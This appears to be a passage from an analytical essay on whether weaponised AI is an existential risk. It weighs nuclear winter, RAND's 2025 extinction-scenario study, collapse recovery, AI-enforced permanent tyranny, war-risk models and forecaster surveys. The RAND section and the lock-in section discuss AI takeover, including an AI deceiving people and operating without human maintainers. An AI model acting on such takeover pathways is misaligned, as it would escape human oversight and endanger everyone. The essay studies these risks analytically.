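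These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, that farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and that half of the grain now fed to animals still goes to animals. A government that slaughtered its herds early and gave people the grain could save many lives. But the estimates also assume that each country shares its food so that nobody eats more than they need while others starve, which may be too optimistic for a country in chaos.

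The largest war in the table may also be unrealistically large. The National Academies' largest scenario involves 2,000 warheads, and they consider it more realistic that a state would use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

### How much soot would rise?

Scientists disagree most about the fires. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and colleagues objected that the simulated fire burned in something like an American suburb, with far less fuel than a crowded South Asian city. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on the amount of fuel.

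Soot can reach the stratosphere even if a firestorm carries it only part of the way. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017. The smoke absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and kept rising into the stratosphere. This is good evidence that smoke can lift itself, but weaker evidence of how much soot a burning city would produce, since concrete, plastic and asphalt do not burn like a forest.

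Past city fires do not settle the matter either. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm in 1945 but Nagasaki did not, and modern cities differ from both. The National Academies note that a blast can put out flames as well as start them, and that nobody fully understands how rubble burns. Their committee, which did no modelling of its own, warns that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to harvest failure. It finds the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how people would respond.

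Billions of lives could depend on the answer, but it matters less for human extinction, because even the worst case in the table leaves at least a billion people alive.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of ways an AI system could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

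They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The RAND team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but many communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to find and kill them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

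The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberately overheating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and accepted this as a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what AI would add. The plot would be very hard to keep secret because of the amount of gas required. The world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, and the plot would need tens of thousands of times as much.

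According to RAND, an AI system would need four things to succeed in any of these scenarios: the goal of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Without that last ability, a pandemic that killed the engineers would also shut down the power stations and data centres that the system needed to hunt for survivors.

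The team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. This matters for weaponised AI because on most indirect pathways nobody wants extinction. A government that launches missiles after a false alarm is trying to save itself. A cult that wanted to kill everyone would have the motive, but its members would probably die before they could reach the last isolated communities.

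Several hazards together would be more dangerous than one alone. The RAND report notes that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A much smaller human population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that the RAND team had set the wrong test, because an attacker who wants control does not have to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. If an AI system took control of humanity in a similar way, it could decide people's fate later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also doubted that a superintelligent system would limit itself to the three methods the team had examined.

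This criticism is fair if the study is used as a general estimate of existential risk, which covers more than extinction. But Rotterdam is a better example of how quickly a country can lose its freedom than of how long the loss lasts, because Allied armies freed the Netherlands within five years.

### Staying alive

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considers extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of the world's population dies but buildings and the climate are unharmed, as might happen in a pandemic. She considers it very unlikely if a nuclear winter or something similar kills 90% of people, and fairly unlikely if a more severe winter combined with biological weapons kills 99.99%.

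Survivors would begin with a "grace period", when they could live on stored food and use tools left behind by the dead. After a disaster that halved the population, Rodriguez expects these supplies to keep some people alive for one to ten years while they learn to farm, fish or hunt. These skills would be hard to learn. Well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers did not know how to find food there. But more than a billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many of them would need to learn much less.

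Humanity is also less likely to die out if the survivors live in more separate groups. Suppose eight million people survive in *n* groups, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^*n*.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

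Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 people, let alone a million, would have a 99% chance of dying out, so the last two rows are less alarming than they look.

The assumption of independence is more questionable. If there were a 5% chance of a winter severe enough to kill every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. A disease that persisted in animals could also reach many groups. Rodriguez accepts that such shared risks would make the calculation too optimistic, but points out that disasters rarely affect every region equally. A nuclear winter might end farming across the Northern Hemisphere but not in all of the Southern.

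Rodriguez guesses that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. Few of the chains of events that start with weaponised AI would plausibly kill that many people.

### Rebuilding industry

In a later draft, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) imagines that people return to hunting and gathering. Modern humans took more than 200,000 years to build an industrial society the first time. People rebuilding after a collapse would have books, scrap metal and machines to copy, and would know what was possible. Rodriguez therefore guesses that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years.

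The draft puts the odds of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. The method is simple. The genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers for about 870,000 years on the figure Rodriguez uses, which suggests an annual extinction risk of roughly one in 870,000. The chance of surviving a recovery that takes *t* years is then:

P(survival) = (1 − 1/870,000)^*t*

This gives 99.99% for 100 years and about 96% for 33,000 years. However, the formula estimates only the chance that people would survive long enough to recover. It assumes that they would rebuild given enough time, which is the point in dispute. Rodriguez now considers permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than the draft implies, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

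The philosopher William MacAskill is also fairly optimistic about recovery. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised his book *What We Owe the Future*, points out that if 99% of people died, the 80 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and some trained engineers. MacAskill's main worry is that industrial societies have already burned much of the easily accessible coal, which survivors might need before they could build solar panels or nuclear reactors.

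Charcoal could replace some of the coal. Brazil still makes iron with charcoal from tree plantations, but forests grow slowly and compete with food crops for land. Expensive energy could not only delay recovery but also trap a society in poverty for a very long time. If output grew by 0.5% a year while the population grew by 0.6%, people would become poorer on average despite technical progress.

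Population could also fail to recover. The essay *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on work by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that populations do not automatically grow and that technological progress depends on having many people. A small population might therefore stay small and poor. Critics reply that cultures that have more children would make up a growing share of the population, and that people without modern contraception would probably have larger families. Birth rates in rich countries today are weak evidence of how many children survivors would have.

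Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, is more pessimistic. In *Are We on the Road to Civilization Collapse?*, he compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. People can recover from a fall from a low rung, but a fall from high enough is fatal. People in ancient societies could return to farming or foraging, whereas most people today depend on specialists for food, and a changed climate might prevent a return to simple farming. Weapons could also remain after the states that controlled them collapse.

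How long the weapons would remain dangerous depends on their type. Modern nuclear warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every twelve years. Without maintenance, most warheads would eventually stop working as designed, though their uranium and plutonium would last much longer. Autonomous weapons also need upkeep, including batteries and spare parts, but a contagious pathogen needs none once it is spreading. Leftover weapons therefore seem most dangerous in the first decades, when the survivors would also be most vulnerable.

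### What past collapses can show

Local civilisations have collapsed many times, and people have usually built new ones. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population recovered within about two centuries. The city of Rome took much longer, regaining its ancient peak population only in the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the western empire fell. In both cases, parts of the world kept their knowledge and functioning states.

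In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn uses several kinds of historical evidence to estimate that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take around 5,000 years in good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. A study of archaeological remains found that most declines in prehistoric populations lasted between 100 and 500 years. Other data suggest that regions took about 2,500 years to progress from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society.

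Even 8,500 years would be short compared with how long humanity could still survive. But the estimate only covers how long each stage takes if it happens, so it isn't evidence that every stage would happen again. Farming arose independently in several regions, which is good evidence that people would reinvent it in a suitable climate. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and then spread. Jehn considers a return to pre-industrial society likely but is unsure about anything beyond it.

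Survivors of a global collapse would also have no outside help. China reduced the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, partly because it could learn from countries that had already industrialised. The survivors could learn from old books, but would have no trading partners to sell them turbines. The archaeological study also found that societies recovered faster if they had suffered frequent setbacks, and modern civilisation has had little such experience.

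No known event has killed more than about a fifth of the world's population, so there is no historical example of the kind of collapse at issue. Nor could there be one that ended in extinction, because nobody would be alive to study it. The historical record is good evidence that civilisation can recover from a regional disaster, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every region failed at once.

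### Worse values after recovery

Even a full technological recovery might leave humanity worse off. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, commented under the summary by A Happier World that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, though neither can be ruled out. Belfield thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. If a brutal regime rebuilt first, it could conquer its neighbours and shape what followed.

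MacAskill expects people after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, trusting and open-minded, and sees today's level of democracy as partly a historical accident. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a 2025 essay, argues that this view is too confident. By its count, democracy seems to have arisen independently about four times, in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois of North America and among the Tlaxcalans of Mexico. The author calls this count weak evidence because it relied on an AI model's ratings of 74 civilisations. The author also expects democracies to survive a nuclear winter better than most other states.

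If democracy had four independent origins, it is rare but not unique, so it might appear again if many independent societies survived. Worse values would become permanent only if something prevented later generations from changing them. Slavery was common for thousands of years, and people still abolished it. A society with worse values would be most dangerous if it built advanced AI before it had time to improve, and used the AI to enforce those values indefinitely.

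### A tyranny that never ends

Suppose a regime has won control of the whole world. If it has the same chance *h* of falling every year, the chance that it still rules after *t* years is:

P(still in power) = (1 − *h*)^*t*

If a regime has a 1% risk of ending each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. At 0.01% a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years but only a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand. Any constant risk, however small, eventually ends the regime. To have a real chance of ruling forever, it would have to keep reducing the risk fast enough that the sum of all future yearly risks was finite.

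A temporary tyranny could still do permanent harm, for example if it caused extinction before it fell. Otherwise, permanence depends on whether AI could remove the things that usually bring dictatorships down.

| How dictatorships end | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | AI systems could continue to pursue the ruler's goals |
| Officers rebel | Portugal, 1974 | Machines could replace the armed forces |
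| Crowds protest | East Germany, 1989 | Surveillance could identify organisers early |
| The economy fails | Soviet Union, 1991 | AI workers could produce what the rulers need |
| Foreign armies win | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Nothing, once no foreign armies remain |

Replacing people with machines matters in several rows of the table. A ruler who needs workers has to feed and educate them, and educated workers can organise. If machines did all the work and fighting, the population would lose its main sources of bargaining power.

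With advanced AI, a regime might no longer depend on human heirs. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. Computers can store many copies of the same information, compare them and correct any that have changed. If AI systems with those goals also controlled all military force, no later generation could vote the regime out or overthrow it.

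Even perfectly stored goals could be ambiguous in new circumstances. A founder's instruction to "protect the nation" might not make clear whether to allow a colony on Mars to govern itself, and two groups of AI systems could interpret it differently and come into conflict. Using identical systems everywhere would reduce this danger, but a single flaw could then disable the whole regime. The founder also could not be sure that the systems had learned the intended goals.

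One participant in the discussion of *Irrecoverable collapse* sees AI locking in values as an outdated idea from early theories of how AI would work, and argues that it would not apply to AI made by copying human brains. Such minds might change their views as people do. This objection does not rule out lock-in, because a regime could choose the kind of AI that suited it, or reset a copied mind whenever it began to disagree.

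A global tyranny would also need functioning factories, communications and weapons, so it would be unlikely to follow immediately from a nuclear war that destroyed all of these. It would be more likely after a war that left one side victorious with its industry intact, or after a disaster severe enough to make people accept emergency powers but too small to stop a government from using them.

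## How likely is a whole chain?

Every indirect pathway needs several things to go wrong in turn. The probability that a whole chain happens is the product of its links, each conditional on the links before it:

P(chain) = P(link 1) × P(link 2, given link 1) × P(link 3, given links 1 and 2) × …

The table applies this to a false alarm during a crisis between nuclear powers. All the figures are invented and cover the rest of this century.

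| Link | With military AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A warning system raises a serious false alarm in a crisis | 30% | 20% |
| A leader launches, given the alarm | 2% | 2% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows, given the launch | 50% | 50% |
| Civilisation collapses, given the war | 20% | 20% |
| The survivors never recover, given the collapse | 5% | 5% |
| Whole chain | 0.003% | 0.002% |

With AI, this chain has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of ending in existential catastrophe. But two-thirds of that risk would exist without AI, because older warning systems also raise false alarms. AI adds the difference between the two columns, which is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. This comparison applies Ord's test for a risk factor to weaponised AI. If AI made false alarms rarer, the difference would be negative.

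A single chain accounts for only part of the risk, because AI might also contribute through a pandemic or a coup. The total risk is the sum of the risks from all such chains, provided that none overlap.

### Clare's estimates for great-power war

Stephen Clare, a researcher who did most of this work at Founders Pledge, has tried to quantify the risk of great-power war. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, which Clare wrote as poppinfresh (2022), considers the United States, China, India and Russia. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a guide for people choosing careers, Clare later revised some of the figures.

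| Event | 2022 estimate, to 2100 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious direct war between great powers | About 35% | About one in three by 2050 |
| War deadlier than the Second World War | About 10% | No new figure |
| Extinction-level war | 0.1% to 1% | 0.025% to 1% this century |
| Existential disaster due to great-power war | 1% to 2% | 0.05% to 2% this century |

Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, which suggests a starting estimate of 2% a year for the risk of a great-power war. At that rate, there was a 21% chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without one (0.98^77). So the long peace might be luck, or nuclear weapons and trade might have made war less likely.

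Clare initially gave a 65% weight to the view that the risk had not changed. On the other view, Clare assumed that the risk had fallen by 80%, from 2% to 0.4% a year, which makes 77 years of peace about 73% likely. The peace is therefore evidence for that view and raises its weight from 35% to 65%. Together, the two views give a 45% chance of war over the next 77 years, somewhat above the 2022 figure. Only the 2% comes from data. If the initial weight on an unchanged risk is 80%, the chance of war is 55%, and if it is 40%, the chance is 35%.

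To estimate how large wars might get, Clare used a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths in wars since 1816. Under a power law, a war ten times as large is rarer by a fixed factor, however large the first war was, so the probability never quite reaches zero. Braumoeller's curve implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing eight billion people. With 50 wars in the next century, the chance of extinction would be about 1.5%.

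Clare considers that too high. The largest war in the data is the Second World War, and an extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times as large. Leaders would also have strong reasons to stop before everyone was dead. But the estimate could also be too low, because the data leave out civilian deaths and include wars fought with cannons and horses. Clare's later range runs from 0.025% to 1%. The low end is the sum of separate guesses of 0.005% each for nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war.

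In *Can a war cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo fitted 111 kinds of curve to yearly war deaths, and the median estimate of extinction risk was about one in 16 trillion a year. Clare accepted that the earlier estimates were too high, but thought this one was far too low for a world with more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo replied that it was only a starting point based on past wars, not a best guess about the future.

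Even the choice of average greatly changes the estimate. The first 33 curves on Grilo's list each gave a probability below one in ten trillion. Adding the 34th, which gave 0.02%, raises their mean to about six in a million, tens of millions of times higher. We cannot tell from past wars alone which curve is right, because none came close to killing everyone.

Clare's 1% to 2% for existential disaster comes from a separate calculation, and more than 99% of it runs through a single kind of chain:

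1. Someone invents a weapon far more destructive than nuclear weapons. Clare thinks this is more than 50% likely.
2. A state uses the weapon. Clare puts this at 30% to 70% if great powers go to war, and 5% to 30% if they do not.
3. The result is an existential catastrophe. This has a 0.5% to 25% chance with a war, and 0.1% to 15% without one.

Other pathways add little because each contains a very unlikely step. For example, Clare gives a 1% chance that a war leads to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that such a regime becomes permanent, or 1 in 10,000 overall. The total is therefore mostly a judgement about weapons that do not exist yet. AI might be one of them, or might help to design one, but little of the estimate concerns the drones and targeting software that armies use today.

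### How much might military AI add?

Suppose military AI raised the chance of great-power war by a fifth, from 35% to 42%, and changed nothing else. If all of the 1% to 2% existential risk in Clare's estimate depended on war, that risk would also rise by a fifth, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

This is an upper bound, because Clare's total includes weapons that states might use without a great-power war. Assuming a 60% chance that such weapons appear and the midpoint of each of Clare's other ranges, the chance of catastrophe is 3.8% if great powers go to war and 0.8% if they do not, or about 1.85% overall. Raising the chance of war to 42% adds 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.37 under the simple calculation.

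The example also treats Clare's figures as the risk without military AI, but Clare was trying to describe the actual future, in which armies will use AI. The 35% may therefore already include AI's effect. If so, the chance of war without AI would be about 29%, and AI would account for 0.17 to 0.33 percentage points.

Other assumptions give very different answers. The table returns to the simple calculation, in which all of the risk depends on war.

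| Assumed effect of military AI | Change in existential risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| War becomes a fifth more likely | +0.2 to +0.4 |
| War becomes a fifth less likely | −0.2 to −0.4 |
| War is as likely as before, but half as likely again to end in existential catastrophe | +0.5 to +1 |
| War becomes a fifth less likely, but a quarter more likely to end in existential catastrophe | 0 |
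| War becomes a fifth more likely, using Clare's later range of 0.05% to 2% | +0.01 to +0.4 |

AI could make war less likely if it gave leaders better warning and more time, or if it made an attack look hopeless. It could also make the wars that still happened worse, and the fourth row shows how the two effects might cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect, so the fifth row is purely an assumption. Someone who thought the first row 60% likely and the second 40% likely would expect AI to add only 0.04 to 0.08 points.

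In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord guessed that great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, to existential risk. A fifth of that is about 0.33 percentage points, which is a similar result. Clare noted how well the 1.7 fits the 1% to 2%, but the match is weak confirmation because Clare already knew Ord's figure. Ord's figure also includes the harm that the threat of war does in peacetime, when rivals build weapons and stop cooperating, which Clare found too uncertain to model.

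### What did the forecasters actually forecast?

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) answered questions about AI disasters between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The report defines a catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow AI progress, where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

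The table compares their median answers with older ones from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and used the same definition of catastrophe. The institute described the tournament in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Cause of the catastrophe | Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with slow progress | Experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
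| AI, with rapid progress | Experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI | Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |

The first two rows are close to a comparison with and without AI, and they differ by eight percentage points by 2100. This difference doesn't isolate the contribution of weaponised AI, because the slow world still contains AI and the question covered every way AI might kill people, including an AI takeover.

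It is also unclear how many indirect pathways the experts counted, because the question was about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". A nuclear war that began with a false alarm from an AI system might or might not qualify. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the remaining dangers were substantial risks on their own. Part of this disagreement is about what to blame on AI rather than how many people will die.

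The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Such an event could start a chain, but the forecast does not cover the later links.

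Estimates of the existential risk from nuclear weapons are much lower than the 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk at around 0.01% over the next century. If both figures were right, only about one nuclear catastrophe in 400 would be existential. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk at one in 1,000 for the century, which is ten times higher. But in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord (2024) wrote that there was no known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation, though he expected those arsenals to grow.

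### Common mistakes

One mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the links as if the links were independent. Suppose there is a 35% chance of great-power war this century and a 2% chance that someone releases an engineered disease. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.7%. But if only a government fighting such a war would release the disease, the chance of both would be 2%, nearly three times as high.

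Ord uses the same arithmetic to question arguments about double catastrophes. Two unrelated disasters that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, so the argument needs a reason why one makes the other more likely. With weaponised AI there often is one, since a government that is losing a war has more cause to use a weapon it has barely tested. But an early link in the chain can also make later ones less likely. Some of the forecasters in 2026 expected a smaller AI disaster to lead to new safety rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

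Splitting a chain into more and more links can make the estimate too low. Ten links with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11%. Some of those links may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened, but people are often reluctant to write down 99%. The product also covers only one route, and leaders who avoid one mistake may still start the same war by making another.

Adding up chains creates a different problem, because chains can overlap, as risk factors do, and the same deaths are then counted more than once. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an essay from 2020, points out that his one-in-ten figure for "unaligned AI" may or may not include AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. If it does, adding a separate figure for that pathway counts it twice. The total is valid only if each catastrophe appears in just one chain.

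A story can also seem likely because it is detailed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, suspected that people are drawn to disasters with several stages because these are easier to picture. But a war between the United States and China is always at least as likely as one that begins when software misreads a collision off Taiwan. The exact times in Johnson's story of a flash war make it easier to follow, but they are not evidence that it will happen. Ord accepted that Wiblin could be right, but warned that people in an argument can always accuse each other of some bias. Asking what evidence supports each link is a better response to a detailed story.

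Finally, when a guess is repeated, people can start to mistake it for a measurement. Ord said that the estimates in *The Precipice* showed only the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. The 2020 essay calls even that surprisingly precise for this subject, and raises the concern that readers will anchor on the figures. Clare expected some of the numbers in the 2022 model to change tenfold with more research.

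Medians can hide how much forecasters disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The survey itself, from February 2026, found a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. But its 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential security, and people who think the danger is small rarely go to such events.

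Forecasts can also be hard to reconcile with each other. In March 2023, Metaculus users gave a 31% chance that a nuclear weapon would explode outside a controlled test before 2035, and the same chance that one would explode in war by 2050. An accident or a terrorist bomb would count only towards the first figure, but it is hard to believe that these possibilities exactly offset the 15 extra years of possible war in the second.

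### Mapping a chain without numbers

Some recent work tries to describe the links more carefully before anyone estimates how likely they are. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help make them, the event is the release of a disease, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin then draws a flowchart of the steps in between, which shows where a safeguard could break the chain. For example, a developer might screen its customers, while a health agency could act only after the release.

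Chin also separates linear risks, which move from one step to the next, from non-linear ones, where effects feed back into their causes. The product formula suits linear risks much better. In an arms race, fear of war leads to new weapons, which increase the fear, so no single figure for either link stays correct for long. Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the 2022 model partly because it left out such loops. A flowchart can show that a loop exists even if nobody knows how strong it is. But Chin's framework gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which pathway deserves the most attention.

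Another approach is to forecast one link at a time. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology and Metaculus asked professional forecasters questions about the United States and China. One was whether either country would build an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications systems before 2028. Forecasters can eventually check the answer, unlike the chance of human extinction. But governments keep such systems secret, so the answer has until 2038 to become public.

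## Is weaponised AI an existential risk in its own right?

Two people can agree on the probability of every step in a chain from weaponised AI to catastrophe and still disagree about whether weaponised AI is an existential risk, simply because they mean different things by "risk". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) notes that the word can refer to an unwanted event, a cause of that event, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Weaponised AI is an existential risk in the second sense if at least one such chain is possible, but it can't be one in the first sense, because a drone or a targeting program is not an event.

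The rest of the disagreement is substantive. It concerns what causes the final damage, whether many small harms can add up to a permanent one, and whether the label "existential risk" draws attention away from people who are dying now.

### A multiplier of other threats

The argument for calling weaponised AI only a risk factor is that something else directly causes the deaths in each scenario. If a false alarm leads to nuclear war, people die from the weapons and the famine that follows, and in an AI-assisted biological attack they die from the disease. In a world without nuclear weapons, the same faulty warning software might start a border clash but could not cause a nuclear winter.

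Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a map of such connections. It starts with the effects of present and near-term AI on relations between states, companies and citizens, on cybersecurity and on social media. Arrows lead from these effects to existential risks that researchers had already identified, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics and unaligned AI. Tension between states has the widest reach, affecting five of the six sources of risk on the map through an AI arms race or a great-power war. They drew no arrow directly from cybersecurity to any existential risk because they think it matters mainly by changing relations between states.

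The map's arrows show which connections exist but not how strong they are, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any ranking based on it speculative. The map is still useful in practice because, if it is roughly right, less hostility between great powers would weaken many chains at once.

Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier". Taken literally, this means AI's contribution depends on the size of the threat it multiplies. Suppose nuclear weapons pose a 0.1% existential risk this century and military AI raises that risk by half, adding 0.05 percentage points. If disarmament first cut the nuclear risk to 0.01%, AI would add only 0.005 points. This dependence on another hazard is a good reason to call AI a risk factor.

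But a multiplier cannot create a threat that did not exist before, and weaponised AI might. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's own map has an arrow from AI surveillance to a stable repressive regime. If that regime were worldwide and permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, even if no bomb or pathogen were used. Dictatorship is much older than AI, but every past dictatorship could fall. If AI removed that possibility, it would supply the feature that made the regime existential. The risk-factor view therefore fits the dictatorship chain badly, although it fits the nuclear and biological chains well.

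### Can anyone draw the line?

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, doubts that there is much of a difference ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Its mathematical argument is that probability works in both directions. If a factor Y makes a risk X more likely, then learning that X has happened also makes Y more likely, because both statements are equivalent to the same inequality:

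P(X given Y) > P(X)  ⇔  P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y)  ⇔  P(Y given X) > P(Y)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a great-power war this century, and an engineered pandemic has a 4% chance of happening if there is a war and a 1% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of a pandemic is then 1.9%. News of a war would raise the chance of a pandemic from 1.9% to 4%, and news of a pandemic would raise the chance of a war from 30% to 63%. Both probabilities slightly more than double, so we can't tell from these figures which event is the risk and which is the risk factor.

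The essay adds that one can calculate the total probability of a factor just as one can for a risk. However, its formula simply adds up the conditional probabilities and leaves out their weights. The correct version is:

P(Y) = P(Y given X₁) × P(X₁) + P(Y given X₂) × P(X₂) + …

X₁, X₂ and so on must cover every possibility without overlapping. In the example, the chance of war is 63% with a pandemic and 29% without one. Weighting these figures by the chances of a pandemic (1.9%) and of no pandemic (98.1%), then adding the results, gives the correct overall chance of 30%. Adding them unweighted would give more than 90%. The error does not weaken the essay's point, because the corrected formula still works equally well for risks and factors.

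One reply to the essay draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation to argue that causes have a direction, even though correlations do not, and that intervening reveals it. Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration, which doesn't show which side is the cause, but pushing a sofa shows that force makes it move. In the example, suppose that war makes a pandemic more likely because a desperate government might release a disease. Preventing the war would then cut the chance of a pandemic from 1.9% to 1%, but preventing the pandemic, perhaps with a vaccine that works against every disease, would leave the chance of war at 30%.

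This defeats the argument from symmetry, but it only puts the events in order and doesn't settle which of them to call the existential risk. The essay also imagines a pandemic that kills much of humanity, followed by a war that permanently destroys what remains of civilisation. People usually think of pandemics as risks and wars as factors, yet here the war does the final damage. If the label belongs to whatever happens last, it depends on an accident of timing. Ord's measure treats the two alike. If humanity would have survived either one alone, preventing either would have prevented the catastrophe.

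A better test is whether something could cause an existential catastrophe in a world otherwise in good shape. A severe enough pandemic might pass this test and also make other dangers worse, so it could be a risk in one causal chain and a factor in another. The essay gives climate change as another example.

The reply that cites Pearl accepts that which name to use also depends on the task. Someone who works on biological security will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent nuclear war between India and Pakistan might treat bioterrorism that way. The distinction is still useful, even though it is relative. A cancer doctor and an official who runs an anti-smoking campaign can agree about lung cancer, though the doctor calls smoking a risk factor and the official regards it as the problem to solve.

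### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh questions the assumption behind both views that a single event causes the catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis holds that AI could cause many lesser disruptions that gradually wear down society's resilience, until it collapses irrecoverably from a shock it could otherwise have survived. This conflicts with *The Precipice*, where Ord reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total.

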